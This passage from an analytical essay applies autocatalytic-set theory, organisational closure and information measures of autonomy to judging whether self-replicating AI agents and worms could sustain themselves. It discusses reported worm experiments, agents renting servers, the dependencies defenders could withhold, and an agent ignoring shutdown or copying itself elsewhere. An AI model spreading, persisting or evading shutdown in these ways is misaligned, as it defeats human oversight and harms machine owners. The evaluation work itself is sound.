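The 98% is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers had to fill gaps in the data. If an enzyme had no known helper molecule, they assigned its reaction to a general catalyst called "Protein" and put "Protein" in the food set. It catalyses 582 reactions, and without it the RAF set loses 1,644 of its 1,787 reactions. A real bacterium has to build its enzymes because its surroundings don't supply them ready-made. Another 219 of the 1,787 reactions were bookkeeping steps that combine several catalysts into one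 and don't exist in the cell. The analysis is good evidence that the cell's small molecules and helper molecules depend on each other, but it assumes that much of the protein-making machinery is already there.

### Net production

A single reaction counts as an RAF set if its inputs and its catalyst are all in the food set. Sousa and colleagues found 63 of these in *E. coli*. A sheet of paper next to a photocopier counts for the same reason if the food set includes blank paper, electricity and the photocopier. The photocopier will produce sheets as long as someone supplies it, but the sheets don't help make more.

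In 2020, Blokhuis, Lacoste and Nghe proposed a different definition that deals with this case. It requires a network to increase the amount of its own members. *Bridging two theoretical frameworks of autocatalysis* (Golnik, Gatter and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that allows for catalysts. This version uses a table called the stoichiometric matrix, *S*, with a row for each item and a column for each reaction. Each entry is the amount of the item that the reaction makes minus the amount it uses up.

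A network is stoichiometrically autocatalytic if we can choose some of its items and reactions that meet two conditions. First, each chosen reaction has at least one chosen item as an output and at least one as an input or catalyst. Second, there is a list *v* of positive numbers, one for each chosen reaction, such that every entry of *Sv* is positive. This means that running each chosen reaction the number of times given in *v* leaves more of every chosen item than before.

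Golnik and colleagues give an example of an RAF set that fails this test. A catalyst from the food set turns food into B, and B then catalyses a second reaction that turns food into C. Both reactions have their inputs and a catalyst, so they form an RAF set. But neither B nor C helps to make B, so B accumulates only as fast as the food-set catalyst produces it.

They also proved that an RAF set must be stoichiometrically autocatalytic if there is no order in which its reactions can start up from the food set alone, with a catalyst already present for each. Such a set needs one of its own products as a catalyst before it can run properly. For an evaluator, this means that a process that needs a first copy of itself to start is more worrying than one that doesn't.

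### A worked example

We can describe a spreading AI agent with three steps:

1. **Gain a host.** A reachable machine becomes a machine under the agent's control.
2. **Install.** The host and a set of public weights become a host with weights on it. The harness counts as part of the weights here, to keep the example small.
3. **Start.** The host with weights, plus power and a network connection, becomes a running copy.

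The food set contains public weights, reachable machines, power and the network. Whatever directs a step is its catalyst, since a model can direct a step many times without being used up.

Suppose an outside model directs all three steps and isn't in the food set. Every input can be built, but none of the steps produces the model, so no step has an available catalyst. The algorithm deletes all three on its first pass, and no RAF set remains.

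Now suppose a running copy can direct all three steps. Running copies are in the buildable set because the third step makes them. Each step then has its inputs and a catalyst, so the algorithm keeps all three.

If the copy can direct the last two steps but needs the outside model to gain a host, the result is the same as if it could direct none. The algorithm deletes "gain a host" on the first pass. The other two steps then have no hosts as inputs, so it deletes them on the second. An evaluator who records each pass can still identify the ability the copy lacks, because it corresponds to the first deletion and the later deletions follow from it.

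Someone also has to start the first copy. In chemistry a first molecule can form by chance, but a television box will not install a language model on itself by chance. An RAF result for software therefore means that the process could continue once someone had started it. This is reasonable to test, because starting a process once is different from maintaining it.

When running copies direct every step, the network also passes the stoichiometric test. The table shows the matrix for the three items outside the food set, and what happens if the agent gains three hosts, installs weights on two of them and starts one copy.

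| | Gain a host | Install | Start | Net change after 3, 2 and 1 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host without weights | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Host with weights | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Running copy | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

If an outside model directs everything, these numbers don't change, but "gain a host" no longer has an input or a catalyst among the three items, so the network fails the test. It still fails if we add the outside model to the food set, although the three steps then form an RAF set. Each copy is then like a sheet from the photocopier. The number of copies can still rise, but only as fast as the outside model produces them.

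| What directs the steps | Is the outside model in the food set? | Steps in the largest RAF set | Do copies help to make copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside model | No | 0 | No |
| Outside model | Yes | 3 | No |
| Running copy for two steps, outside model for one | No | 0 | Not without the outside model |
| Running copy for two steps, outside model for one | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| Running copy | Doesn't matter | 3 | Yes |

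As the fourth row shows, a lineage can grow through its own activity and still depend completely on one outside server. A test of net production detects the growth but not the dependence, so evaluators still need to choose the food set carefully.

### The device experiment of October 2026

In Zhou and Freeman's network test, GLM-5.2 was the outside model, running on its own server. The models it installed were copies, but they catalysed nothing, so they were not units. The algorithm therefore deletes everything unless the food set includes that server.

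If we add the server to the food set, all three steps remain, but it is less clear whether the worm would then pass the stoichiometric test. According to 华尔街见闻, each device launched the next generation of the worm once its installed model was working. If so, the copied harnesses probably took part in the spread, and each new device made further spread easier as long as the server kept responding. That matches the fourth row of the table better than the second.

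The food set in this test was also unusually favorable. Saxton notes that the model moved between the emulated devices through a debugging port that required no password, so "reachable machines" here means machines with an unprotected port.

The worm that Guan and colleagues built gives a different result, because it launched independent replicas and ran its model on captured machines. If the food set includes vulnerable machines, running copies can direct every step, so every step stays in the set. But only machines with a GPU could run the model. If we take the GPU machines out of the food set, no captured machine can direct a step, and the only catalyst left is the machine from which the researchers released the worm.

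### Rented servers and the people who sell them

Suppose the agent can't break into machines and has to rent them. This replaces the first step with two others. The agent sells a service to customers, and then it uses the money to rent a server. Renting also requires a seller to approve the account. The seller is still there afterwards and can approve another account, so the seller is a catalyst by the definition.

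Renting needs both the agent and the seller, but under Hordijk's definition any one catalyst is enough. Sousa and colleagues had the same problem with enzymes that need several helper molecules. They added a reaction that combines the helpers into a single item, which then acts as the catalyst. The same method works here, with "agent plus willing seller" as the combined item.

If customers and sellers are in the food set, all four steps survive and the agent is self-sustaining. If sellers are left out, the algorithm deletes renting, and then the other three steps because there are no hosts. The agent is the same in both analyses, so the verdict depends entirely on whether we treat people as part of the surroundings.

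Whether customers and sellers belong in the food set depends on the question being asked. They do if the question is whether the process sustains itself, because they are not deliberately keeping the agent running. To test whether people could stop the process, the analyst should remove everything from the food set that someone could realistically withhold, then run the algorithm again. An agent with customers and a rented server passes the first test but fails the second.

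The answer changes again if the agent can both rent machines and break into them. Without the sellers, the algorithm deletes renting but keeps the route through captured machines. Golnik and colleagues describe a chemical network with the same structure, which has two interchangeable sources at each of two points. Using either source or both at each point gives nine RAF sets, all of which share one loop in which the products help to make each other. An agent with two ways to gain hosts and two ways to get weights also has nine combinations, and in all of them it has to start a copy. Defenders who close a single route may achieve very little, but a measure that stops copies from starting would work against all nine.

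Sousa and colleagues' work on the *E. coli* food set shows how to look for such dependence. They removed each of the 438 food items in turn and found that 117 mattered. Removing most of those made little difference, but removing any one of seven cut the RAF set by more than 1,000 reactions. Removing any one of the other 321 had no effect, but removing them all at once shrank the set, because some were substitutes for each other. For example, the cell's reactions can get started with any one of the energy carriers ATP, ADP or GTP, so only losing all three does harm. Cloud companies are probably substitutes in the same way, so a test that withdraws only one would wrongly suggest that the agent doesn't need any.

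Knowing the smallest food set that keeps a process going would be useful, but Sousa and colleagues proved that finding it is NP-complete, so no efficient method for large networks is known. They instead used a randomised search, which always ended with a set of 123 items. For an evaluator with a short list of supplies, a computer could quickly try every combination, since twelve supplies have only 4,096.

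### Culture, tools and the economy

RAF theory has supporters outside chemistry. In 2013 Hordijk suggested in the journal *BioScience* that an economy could be an autocatalytic set. Production turns materials into goods, and some goods, such as tools, catalyze further production.

In 2017, the psychologist Liane Gabora and Steel applied the theory to the origin of culture, treating memories and ideas as the items and one idea calling up another as a reaction. They proposed that early human minds needed something in the surroundings to set off each reaction, and that culture became possible when ideas could set off one another. This is quite similar to the difference between a model that needs a prompt at every step and an agent that directs itself.

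These applications are suggestive but hard to falsify. A chemist can add a metal ion to a test tube and measure whether a reaction speeds up, but it is much less clear how to test whether one memory catalyses another, or whether a bank catalyses the building of a factory. If theorists can choose the catalysts freely, they can find RAF sets almost anywhere.

A mathematical result supports this worry. In *Minimality in Reflexive and Stoichiometric Autocatalysis*, Golnik, Gatter and colleagues (2026) proved that if a group of reactions can build all its inputs from the food set, there are infinitely many ways to assign catalysts that make it an RAF set. In the worked example, even when an outside model directs everything, an analyst could make all three steps qualify as an RAF set by listing electricity as the catalyst of each one, because computers do need electricity and it is in the food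 set. The result would be worthless, because the analyst would have left out the outside model, which decides what the computers do.

### What an evaluator can use

Despite these problems, the method gives evaluators two things that a success rate does not, a yes or no for a stated food set and, if the answer is no, the missing catalysts. Two evaluators who disagree can compare their lists and find the item that only one of them assumed. Evaluators could prevent much of the abuse by fixing the food set before the test and requiring an experiment for each catalysis assignment. For example, if an evaluator lists a running copy as the catalyst for installing weights, an experiment should have shown a running copy installing them.

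Catalysis is a matter of degree, though, and the algorithm requires a yes or no for each assignment. If a small model had succeeded at every step at least once, an evaluator might list it as a catalyst for all of them, even if it usually failed to complete the whole sequence. The algorithm would then report an RAF set that doesn't work in practice.

One remedy is to repeat the analysis with different cut-offs. Suppose a copy gains a host in 40% of attempts, installs weights in 80% and starts another copy in 90%. The RAF set survives if a catalyst has to succeed at least 30% of the time, but disappears if it has to succeed at least half the time. The highest cut-off at which a set survives is 40%, the success rate of the weakest step. If the agent had another way to gain hosts that worked 60% of the time, the figure would rise to 60%. This number would be easy to compare between models, although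 it still wouldn't capture mistakes that carry over from one step to the next.

A list of reactions can also leave out steps that an agent may find. Guan and colleagues' worm worked out a new approach for each machine, so no list written beforehand could have contained them all. Adding reactions can never destroy an RAF set, so a "yes" still holds if the evaluator missed some, but a "no" means only that the listed steps would not be enough. Evaluators should therefore put much less trust in a "no" when they are testing a capable agent, and should describe steps broadly ("gain a host") where they can.

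The most serious limitation is that the definition leaves out rates, such as how fast a step runs, how quickly the food runs out and how often copies fail. The stoichiometric test has the same gap, because the analyst may choose any positive numbers for how often each reaction runs, even ones the real process couldn't match. If each unit takes ten days to make a copy but lasts only five days on average, it makes about half a copy before it is lost, and the lineage dies out. The algorithm would return the same three surviving steps for that lineage as for a worm that doubled every hour.

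## Organisational closure: when a system rebuilds the parts that keep it running

The RAF method treats every catalyst as permanent. Once an evaluator lists a running copy as able to direct a step, the algorithm treats it as always able to do so, although real copies crash and the machines they run on wear out. Three accounts from theoretical biology address this by requiring a system to rebuild the parts that do its work, but they differ about which parts those are.

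### Autopoiesis

Maturana and Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-producing, in the early 1970s. *Autopoiesis and Critical Social Systems Theory* (2010) quotes their full definition. It describes a network of processes that produces components, and it sets two conditions:

- Through their interactions, the components continuously regenerate the network that produced them.
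- The components make the network a distinct unit in space by determining where it begins and ends.

A cell meets both conditions, because it makes its own enzymes and the membrane that holds them together. Maturana and Varela called a system "allopoietic" if it makes something other than itself. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (Connor and Defant, 2026) gives the example of a car factory, which makes cars rather than factories.

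Reproduction isn't part of the definition, so bacteria that kept rebuilding themselves but never divided would still be autopoietic. An agent could likewise be autopoietic without copying itself, and spreading to thousands of machines would not by itself make a lineage autopoietic.

Critics think the definition of autopoiesis is too loose. García-Valdecasas (2021) argues in *On the naturalisation of teleology* that non-living autocatalysis already has its defining features. Montévil and Mossio (2015) object in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* that the definition doesn't specify which parts depend on each other and how. Without those details, it is hard to distinguish a cell from other circular processes, such as the water cycle.

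### Closure to efficient causation

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen tried to solve this problem by separating what a process transforms from what transforms it. If *b* = *f*(*a*), the question "why *b*?" has two answers, "because of *a*" (the ingredient) and "because of *f*" (the maker). Following Aristotle, Rosen called these the material cause and the efficient cause. A physicist usually takes *f* as a law of nature and doesn't ask what made it. In an organism, *f* might be a set of enzymes, and something inside the organism made them.

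Rosen held that a system is alive if and only if it is closed to efficient causation, meaning that every maker in the system is made within it. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, give the three mappings:

1. **Metabolism:** *B* = *f*(*A*). The makers *f* turn outside materials *A* into the cell's chemical network *B*.
2. **Repair:** *f* = Φ(*B*). A repair function Φ uses that network to rebuild *f*.
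3. **Replication:** Φ = *B*(*f*). The network *B* acts on *f* to rebuild the repair function. "Replication" here means renewing Φ, and has nothing to do with copying the organism.

The third mapping prevents an infinite regress. If some new function rebuilt Φ, another would have to rebuild that function, and so on. Rosen avoided this by having *B*, which the system already makes, rebuild Φ, so only *A* comes from outside.

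This requirement is stricter than the one for an RAF set, which can take its catalysts from the food set. In *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) call it uncontroversial that an organism must generate its own catalysts. In practice, though, the makers are hard to find, and Montévil and Mossio think Rosen's account is too abstract to help much with that.

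### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio replace Rosen's makers with constraints, which they define by how long things last. Take a process that turns *A* into *B* over a time scale τ. Something, *C*, is a constraint on that process if it meets two conditions:

- The process has a different result, or runs at a different speed, under the influence of *C*.
- The features of *C* that make this difference stay unchanged over τ.

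For example, blood vessels carry oxygen to every cell and have the same shape before and after blood circulates. They change over months, so they are a constraint on oxygen transport but not on everything that happens in the body. An enzyme changes briefly while it holds a molecule but returns to its original state when the reaction ends, so it is also a constraint.

Constraints wear out over longer periods, so something has to rebuild them. Constraint A depends on constraint B if B channels a process that produces the features A needs to function. For example, an enzyme depends on ribosomes, which assemble proteins, and on the messenger RNA that ribosomes read. The dependence is direct if no later step in production also shapes those features.

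A set of constraints is closed if:

- each one depends directly on at least one other in the set
- each one helps to produce at least one other in the set
- the set doesn't split into two separate closed sets.

Montévil and Mossio illustrate this with a network of five constraints. The second, third and fourth are closed, because each depends on another of the three and helps to produce another. The first depends on other constraints but helps to produce none, so it is outside the closed set. The fifth is also outside, because it helps to produce other constraints without depending on any, but it still acts on the closed set as one of its outside conditions. Closure therefore always holds relative to some outside conditions, much as an RAF result holds relative to a food set.

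The water cycle fails this test. The slope of the ground channels the river, but the cycle would exist whether or not the river reshaped the slope. Sarti and Citti (2026), in *A heterogenetic theory of living systems*, point out that closure is mathematically a fixed point in both Rosen's account and this one, meaning that applying the system's activity to its own parts gives the same parts back.

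### A flame, a virus and an agent that pays its bills

The candle flame fails all three tests. It builds no boundary, and it doesn't make its wick. Under the third account, closure needs at least two constraints that maintain each other. The flame's heat and rising air arguably form one constraint, because they channel wax vapour and oxygen into the flame. The wick is another, but the flame only burns it away.

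*The role of self-maintaining resilient reaction networks in the origin and evolution* (2022) uses resilience as another way to separate flames from living networks. Flames maintain themselves, but they survive far fewer disturbances. Living networks keep reserves, correct deviations and can often make the same thing by different routes. An agent with two ways to gain machines has some of this resilience even if it fails every test of closure.

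A virus isn't autopoietic, because the host cell makes its protein coat. It also fails Rosen's test, because the host makes the ribosomes. It is less clear whether a virus has closure under the third account. Poliovirus has an RNA genome that ribosomes can read directly, and that genome encodes the enzyme that copies it. Each is needed to make the other, so the two arguably form a closed set, but only if we treat the living cell as an outside condition. López-Díaz and Gershenson judge viruses in isolation and conclude that they are not autonomous.

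The agent that rents a server and pays for it from its earnings gives a similar result. It fails the first two tests because it makes neither the chip nor the operating system's protections that separate it from other programs. But its running process and its account with the cloud company maintain each other, since the process earns the money that keeps the account open and the account lets the agent restart the process after a crash. Neither is used up by its work. The process is unchanged after answering a customer, as is the account after an hour of computing.

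| Case | Autopoietic? | Closed in Rosen's sense? | Closure of constraints? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | No, it builds no boundary | No, it doesn't make the wick | No, it maintains at most one constraint |
| Poliovirus | No, the host makes its coat | No, the host makes the ribosomes | Arguably, given a living cell |
| Self-paying agent | No, it doesn't make its boundary | No, it doesn't make the chip | Yes for a while, given customers and a willing cloud company |

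The last column is too lenient a test of whether an agent is independent of people, because a cloud company could shut that agent down in a minute.

### The dependency graph of a software agent

We can apply the same method to every part of such an agent. The table lists what it takes to renew each part. The replacement times are round numbers for illustration, and an evaluator would have to measure them for a particular agent.

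| Part | What renews it | Replacement time | Does the agent renew it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running process | Weights, operating system, credentials and hardware | 1 week | Yes, by restarting it |
| Credentials | The running process and the company that issues them | 3 months | Only if the company agrees |
| Operating system | The running process and public installation files | 1 year | Yes, by installing it on a fresh server |
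| Weights file | The running process and another copy of the file | 3 years | Yes, by copying it |
| Host hardware | The cloud company and chip factories | 5 years | No |
| Power | The electricity grid | Continuous | No |

If we draw the table as a graph, with an arrow from each part to whatever renews it, we get three loops, all of which pass through the running process. In the first, the process needs the weights to start, and the weights need a process to copy them before the disk fails. In the second, the process needs an operating system, which a process has to install on each new server. The process, the weights and the operating system together form a closed set. The third loop links the process to its credentials, which are part of the closed set if we assume the company's agreement. Otherwise they are outside it, as the hardware is.

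The computer uses up electricity, so electricity isn't a constraint. In Rosen's terms it is an ingredient, like food for an animal. An agent could therefore be organisationally closed and still stop as soon as it lost power.

#### How the period changes the result

Montévil and Mossio point out that closure can't be seen at a single moment. For an adult mammal, they suggest considering processes lasting from a fraction of a second to a large part of its life. Whether software shows closure also depends heavily on the period considered.

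Over one day, hardly anything in the table needs replacing. A program that can't repair itself would do as well as one that could rebuild almost everything, so an evaluator learns very little about closure from a one-day test. Over a month, the agent has to restart its process several times. After three months it needs new credentials, and after five years new hardware. Guan and colleagues' worm ran for seven days at a time, barely long enough on these figures for the first replacement.

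A lineage can get round some of these limits by moving to another machine when one fails. Montévil and Mossio describe something similar in cells, which repair their population of enzymes by replacing individual ones. A lineage that keeps capturing machines repairs its population of hosts in the same way, perhaps within hours, but it doesn't make chips. If people stopped making them, the lineage would eventually run out of machines, however well it moved between them. Whether AI could take over chip production depends on physical supply chains.

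An animal's lifespan is a natural period to consider, but a lineage of software has no obvious equivalent. The most sensible choice seems to be the longest time that people could safely wait for the lineage to die out. If it could do serious harm within a month, chips that will fail in five years would not stop it in time.

### Could software ever be closed?

Some theorists think that no program could be closed, even in principle. If they are right, evaluators could rule out closure without testing for it. There are three main arguments for this view.

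#### Rosen's argument from computability

Rosen's argument has the following steps:

1. A living system is closed to efficient causation.
2. No system that is closed in this way has a model that a computer could run.
3. A computer can run any program, so every program has such a model.
4. Therefore no program is closed in this way, or alive.

The dispute is mostly about step 2. Rosen argued that if a computer could run a model of a system, the system's parts could be separated so that each appearance of a part was its own physical state. In a closed loop, the same part appears as both maker and product. Separating these appearances creates a new part that needs its own maker, and so on without end.

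Mossio and colleagues reply with an actual program. They write Rosen's equations in lambda calculus, a notation that can express anything a computer can compute and in which a function can take any function as its input, including itself. Writing *fA* for "*f* applied to *A*", the equations are *B* = *fA*, *f* = Φ*B* and Φ = *Bf*. Substituting for *B* and Φ gives

*f* = ((*fA*)*f*)(*fA*).

So *f* must stay the same under the operation on the right-hand side, which we can call *G*. Lambda calculus has a standard operator, *Y*, for which *YG* = *G*(*YG*) for any *G*. Setting *f* = *YG* therefore solves the equation, and *B* and Φ follow from *f*. The program *f* writes a program *B*, which writes a program Φ, which writes *f*. The regress that worried Rosen is ordinary recursion, which a short program can describe even if running it would never finish.

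This reply refutes the claim that the equations have no computable solution, but its solution is rather trivial. To work out *f*, a computer first has to work out *fA*, which requires *f* again, so it would run for ever without producing a result. An arithmetical example that Letelier and colleagues published in 2006 is better evidence that closure can be both computable and non-trivial, although they recognised that it had little biological interest.

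Other critics attacked Rosen's proof directly, and his supporters defended it. One defence is that closure is "impredicative", meaning that it defines a thing by referring to a collection that already includes it, and that computers can't handle such definitions. Mossio and colleagues answer that Rosen's equations are only recursive, and that a programming theory called System F handles impredicative definitions anyway. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that Rosen's argument treats living systems as unchanging in time and independent of their material. Real organisms change over time and depend on their material, since their parts wear out at different rates.

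Mossio and colleagues nevertheless concede a point that depends on Rosen's distinction between a simulation, which reproduces what a system does, and a model, whose own makers correspond to those of the system. The only real maker in a computer is the hardware that reads and carries out the instructions, and no computer that people have built makes its own hardware. Even if the three programs write each other, they all run on a chip that none of them made.

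That seems right, but it is a fact about today's factories, not about computability. If robots directed by a program built the chips that ran it, the whole system of programs, robots and factories might be closed, but Step 3 covers only the program. López-Díaz and Gershenson similarly conclude that closure doesn't depend on what a system is made of and that a synthetic system could have it.

#### The argument from the observer

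A second argument starts from what computation is:

1. Whether a system maintains itself is a physical fact, which doesn't depend on how anyone describes it.
2. Whether a machine is performing a particular computation does depend on how someone describes it.
3. Therefore a computation can't maintain itself.

In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) defend step 2 by arguing that the physical facts don't determine which states of a machine to count, where its boundary lies or what its states represent, so an observer has to choose. Philosophers such as Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski disagree, and treat computation as a real property of certain organised mechanisms. Bishop and Nasuto reply that describing the mechanism involves the same choices.

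They argue against the claim that computation could produce consciousness, and their argument is much weaker against self-maintenance. They cite the philosopher John Searle's remark that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. But when a worm copies itself to another computer, the copying isn't simulated. The second disk holds the file, and the disk's owner loses the space whatever anyone thinks the file means. Even if the argument works, it shows only that we should look for closure in machines and their programs together, and the dependency graph already includes both.

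#### The argument from unlisted possibilities

In 2022, Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued that organisms do something that algorithms can't:

1. To keep itself going in a changing world, an organism has to find new uses for the things around it.
2. Nobody can list all these uses in advance. A screwdriver can also open a tin of paint or wedge a door.
3. An algorithm can only search a set of possibilities that someone has already defined.
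4. Therefore an algorithm can't maintain itself as an organism does.

López-Díaz and Gershenson share part of this concern, warning that conventional models of change over time fix the relevant possibilities from the start. Sarti and Citti try to avoid this with equations whose operators can change, and give a numerical simulation.

The weak step is the third. It describes a chess program well, but nobody gave Guan and colleagues' worm a list of the attacks it produced. Every genome is a string of four chemical letters, and evolution has still produced things that nobody could have listed, so it doesn't help the argument that all of the worm's outputs were strings of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The argument might show that current agents are worse than organisms at finding new uses for things, but not that they can't find enough of them to keep running.

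#### Attempts to build a closed program

Researchers have also tried to settle the question by writing such programs. In *Autopoiesis*, Varela (1974) presented a computer simulation of a minimal autopoietic system, so at least one of the idea's founders saw no problem with a computable model. Letelier and colleagues later argued that autopoietic systems are a kind of Rosen system. If they are, and Rosen was right that such systems have no computable model, then no simulation has captured autopoiesis.

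Connor and Defant present a recent candidate called Minary, in which a group of "perspectives" respond to random signals. Each response is the signal, minus a fixed number for that perspective's competence, plus a learned correction. The system updates each correction by comparing the perspective's response with the group's average. Every perspective receives the same signals, so the signals cancel out, and the corrections depend only on the fixed competences and on which topics came up. Connor and Defant prove that the corrections settle into a stable statistical pattern and argue that this closed learning loop makes Minary autopoietic.

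The theorem is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because Minary regenerates only a table of corrections. Its designers supplied the perspectives, the competences and the update rule, and the system rebuilds none of them. Maturana and Varela required the components to regenerate the network that produced them. A restarting agent that copies its own weights comes closer to meeting that requirement than Minary does.

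### Does a lack of closure make software safe?

Software that isn't autonomous in the biologists' sense could still be very dangerous, because a system doesn't have to be closed to spread or persist against people's wishes. Viruses have spread for billions of years without making ribosomes, using the ones that cells make for themselves. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that viruses, though not autonomous, strongly affect what happens inside their hosts.

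An AI lineage could benefit from people in the same way. It wouldn't need to make its own chips as long as people were making them for other reasons. Closure isn't enough to make a system dangerous either. A jar of ordinary yeast is closed under all three accounts, and anyone can kill it with boiling water.

A system that lacks closure depends on things it can't make itself, and people can withhold them. Vaccination eradicated smallpox by leaving the virus too few new hosts, without harming the hosts. Defenders do the equivalent when they patch computers. Taking away chips or electricity would work even against a lineage that could get past every patch, but everyone else would lose them too.

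Farnsworth (2023) draws a more useful distinction in *How biological codes break causal chains to enable autonomy for organisms*, arguing that autonomy requires two kinds of independence. The first, independence of constitution, is Rosen's closure. The second, independence of control, means that outside events reach the organism as signals that it can respond to in different ways, instead of forcing a particular result. Software agents have very little of the first but may have quite a lot of the second. An agent that receives a shutdown request as a message could comply, ignore it or copy itself elsewhere. Cutting the power isn't a signal in this sense, because the agent has no chance to respond.

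### What an evaluator can measure

The dependency graph suggests two measurements. The first is the share of parts needing replacement in a given period that the agent replaces itself. The second is the time from when outsiders stop replacing parts until the first failure of a part that the agent does not replace.

The figures in the earlier table show how these can differ. The figures exclude power and are based on the assumption that the agent can't renew its credentials without the company.

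| Period | Parts that need replacing | Parts the agent renews | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 6 months | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 years | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 4 years | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 6 years | 5 | 3 | 60% |

The agent would lose its credentials after three months in all of these cases except the first, which is shorter than that. Yet the share is higher at four years than at six months, even though the agent would have stopped long before four years. The share also depends on how the evaluator divides the system into parts. Counting the operating system as three parts would raise it without making the agent more independent. The share may be useful for comparing versions of an agent against one fixed list of parts, but it would make a poor threshold.

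The time to failure is harder to manipulate and easier to interpret, and defenders can use it to find the part they should concentrate on. It rises from three months to five years if the company's agreement counts as an outside condition, so the evaluator has to report the list of conditions with it.

For a lineage, the first failure may not matter. Suppose it occupies 20 machines, about as many as Guan and colleagues' worm reached on average, and each machine lasts five years on average. If the machines fail independently and an old machine is no more likely to fail than a new one, the first failure comes after about three months (5/20 of a year). Even if the lineage never gains another machine, the last failure comes after about 18 years (5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20)). The useful figure is therefore the time until the lineage has no working substitute for some part it needs.

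Evaluators can't wait 18 years, but they can make parts fail early by revoking credentials, wiping disks and switching off machines. Such a test would show whether the agent can replace each part. Evaluators would need separate records to find out how long the parts last in ordinary use.

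## Information measures of autonomy

To make parts of a system fail, an evaluator needs access to the system and a list of its parts. Some information theorists have proposed measures of autonomy that need only a record of what a system and its surroundings did over time. Most of these measure how well the system's own past predicts its future. A different kind of test alters the information a system holds about its surroundings and records whether the system survives.

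### Predicting a system from its own past

These measures are based on entropy, which quantifies uncertainty in bits. If *X* takes each value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy is *H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains once we know *Y*.

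Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, tentatively proposed measuring how much a system's present state helps to predict its next state when we already know what the environment has been doing:

*A* = *H*(*S*′ | *E*) − *H*(*S*′ | *S*, *E*)

Here *S* is the system's present state, *S*′ is its next state, and *E* is the recent history of the environment. This works well when the system can't influence its environment. If the system fully controls its environment, knowing *E* would hide the system's own effects, so they leave it out:

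*A*\* = *H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*′ | *S*)

Suppose an agent is either working or idle each hour, and an operator sends it one message an hour. The table gives both measures, in bits, for four simple agents, where *E* is the latest message.

| What decides the agent's next state | *A* | *A*\* |
|---|---|---|
| Random messages, "work" or "stop", which the agent obeys | 0 | 0 |
| Messages that alternate between "work" and "stop", which the agent obeys | 0 | 1 |
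| Random messages, "switch" or "stay", which the agent obeys | 1 | 0 |
| A timer that alternates between working and idle, whatever the messages | 1 | 1 |

The two measures give different results for the agent that obeys "switch" and "stay". Neither the agent's present state nor the operator's message alone predicts the agent's next state, but together they determine it, so there is no good way to divide the predictive information between agent and operator.

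The alternating messages cause a different problem. An agent might alternate by itself while the operator's messages merely repeat what the agent did an hour earlier. Its log would be identical to that of an agent that obeys alternating messages, so no calculation on the log could determine who is in control. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore define a causal version of their measure for cases where the analyst knows how the system and environment affect each other. An evaluator could learn this by forcing the agent to stay idle and checking whether the messages change.

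Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, uses regression instead, which suits quantities such as hourly spending. The analyst fits one model that predicts the system's next value from the environment's past alone, and a second that also uses the system's own past. The measure, G-autonomy, is

ln(σ₁² / σ₂²)

where σ₁² is the variance of the first model's prediction errors and σ₂² is the variance of the second's. If the system's own past reduces the variance from 4 to 1, its G-autonomy is ln 4, or about 1.39. If its past adds nothing, the score is 0. In Seth's simulation of predation, evolutionary adaptation raised the score. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) extends the approach to several variables at once. Regression usually needs less data than estimating the probability of every state, but an ordinary linear model will miss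 relationships that aren't roughly linear.

### Timers and the choice of grain

The timer gets the maximum score on both of Bertschinger and colleagues' measures, although it maintains nothing. A program that only switches between two states would therefore count as fully self-determined until someone turned it off.

*Autonomy in Music-Generating Systems* (Bown and Martin, 2012) describes the same problem with a tape player. After enough playings, its past output predicts its future output perfectly, and a musician playing along has no effect on it. Bown and Martin suggest excluding completely predictable systems, though this could miss a tape so long and varied that nobody would hear it repeat. They also suggest recording different variables, such as which tape is in the machine and whether it is playing, neither of which the tape player determines.

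Measured autonomy also depends on the time step. From one second to the next, a driverless car's own past predicts its speed much better than its passenger's behaviour does. Over an afternoon, the destinations the passenger entered predict where the car goes. Similarly, an AI agent's individual commands may depend little on its operator, while its daily tasks are ones the operator assigned. An evaluator could correctly report high autonomy for the commands and low autonomy for the tasks, so a single figure would mislead. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) warn in *The Information Theory of Individuality* that the relevant patterns may not appear at all over very short or very long periods.

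Bown and Martin also discuss "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid in a simulation called the Game of Life. A glider's state predicts its movement well through empty space, but most collisions destroy the glider, and a measure based on its state is then undefined. This gap is serious for evaluators of replication, who mostly want to know whether a process will keep going.

### Where the system ends

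All of these measures require someone to decide what counts as the system. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, want to discover the boundary from the data. They treat an individual as any group of variables that carries information from its past into its future, whether or not it has a membrane or reproduces. They call *A*\* "organismal" individuality and *A* "colonial" individuality, and add a measure of how far the environment drives the system:

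*nC* = *H*(*S*′ | *S*) − *H*(*S*′ | *S*, *E*)

This is how much information the environment adds about the next state once we know the present one. It is 1 bit for the agent that obeys random messages and 0 bits for the timer.

Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that *A* and *A*\* can never fall as the system grows. An analyst who looks for the boundary by adding variables until the system's individuality stops rising therefore can't fix it precisely without a penalty for size, and the choice of penalty partly determines where the boundary falls.

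The result for the worm in Zhou and Freeman's network test depends on the choice of boundary. The system directs itself if it includes the server running GLM-5.2, but if the server is part of the environment, most of what happens on the devices comes from outside. Adding the researchers to the system as well could only raise *A* and *A*\*, so a high score might just mean that the evaluator chose a wide boundary.

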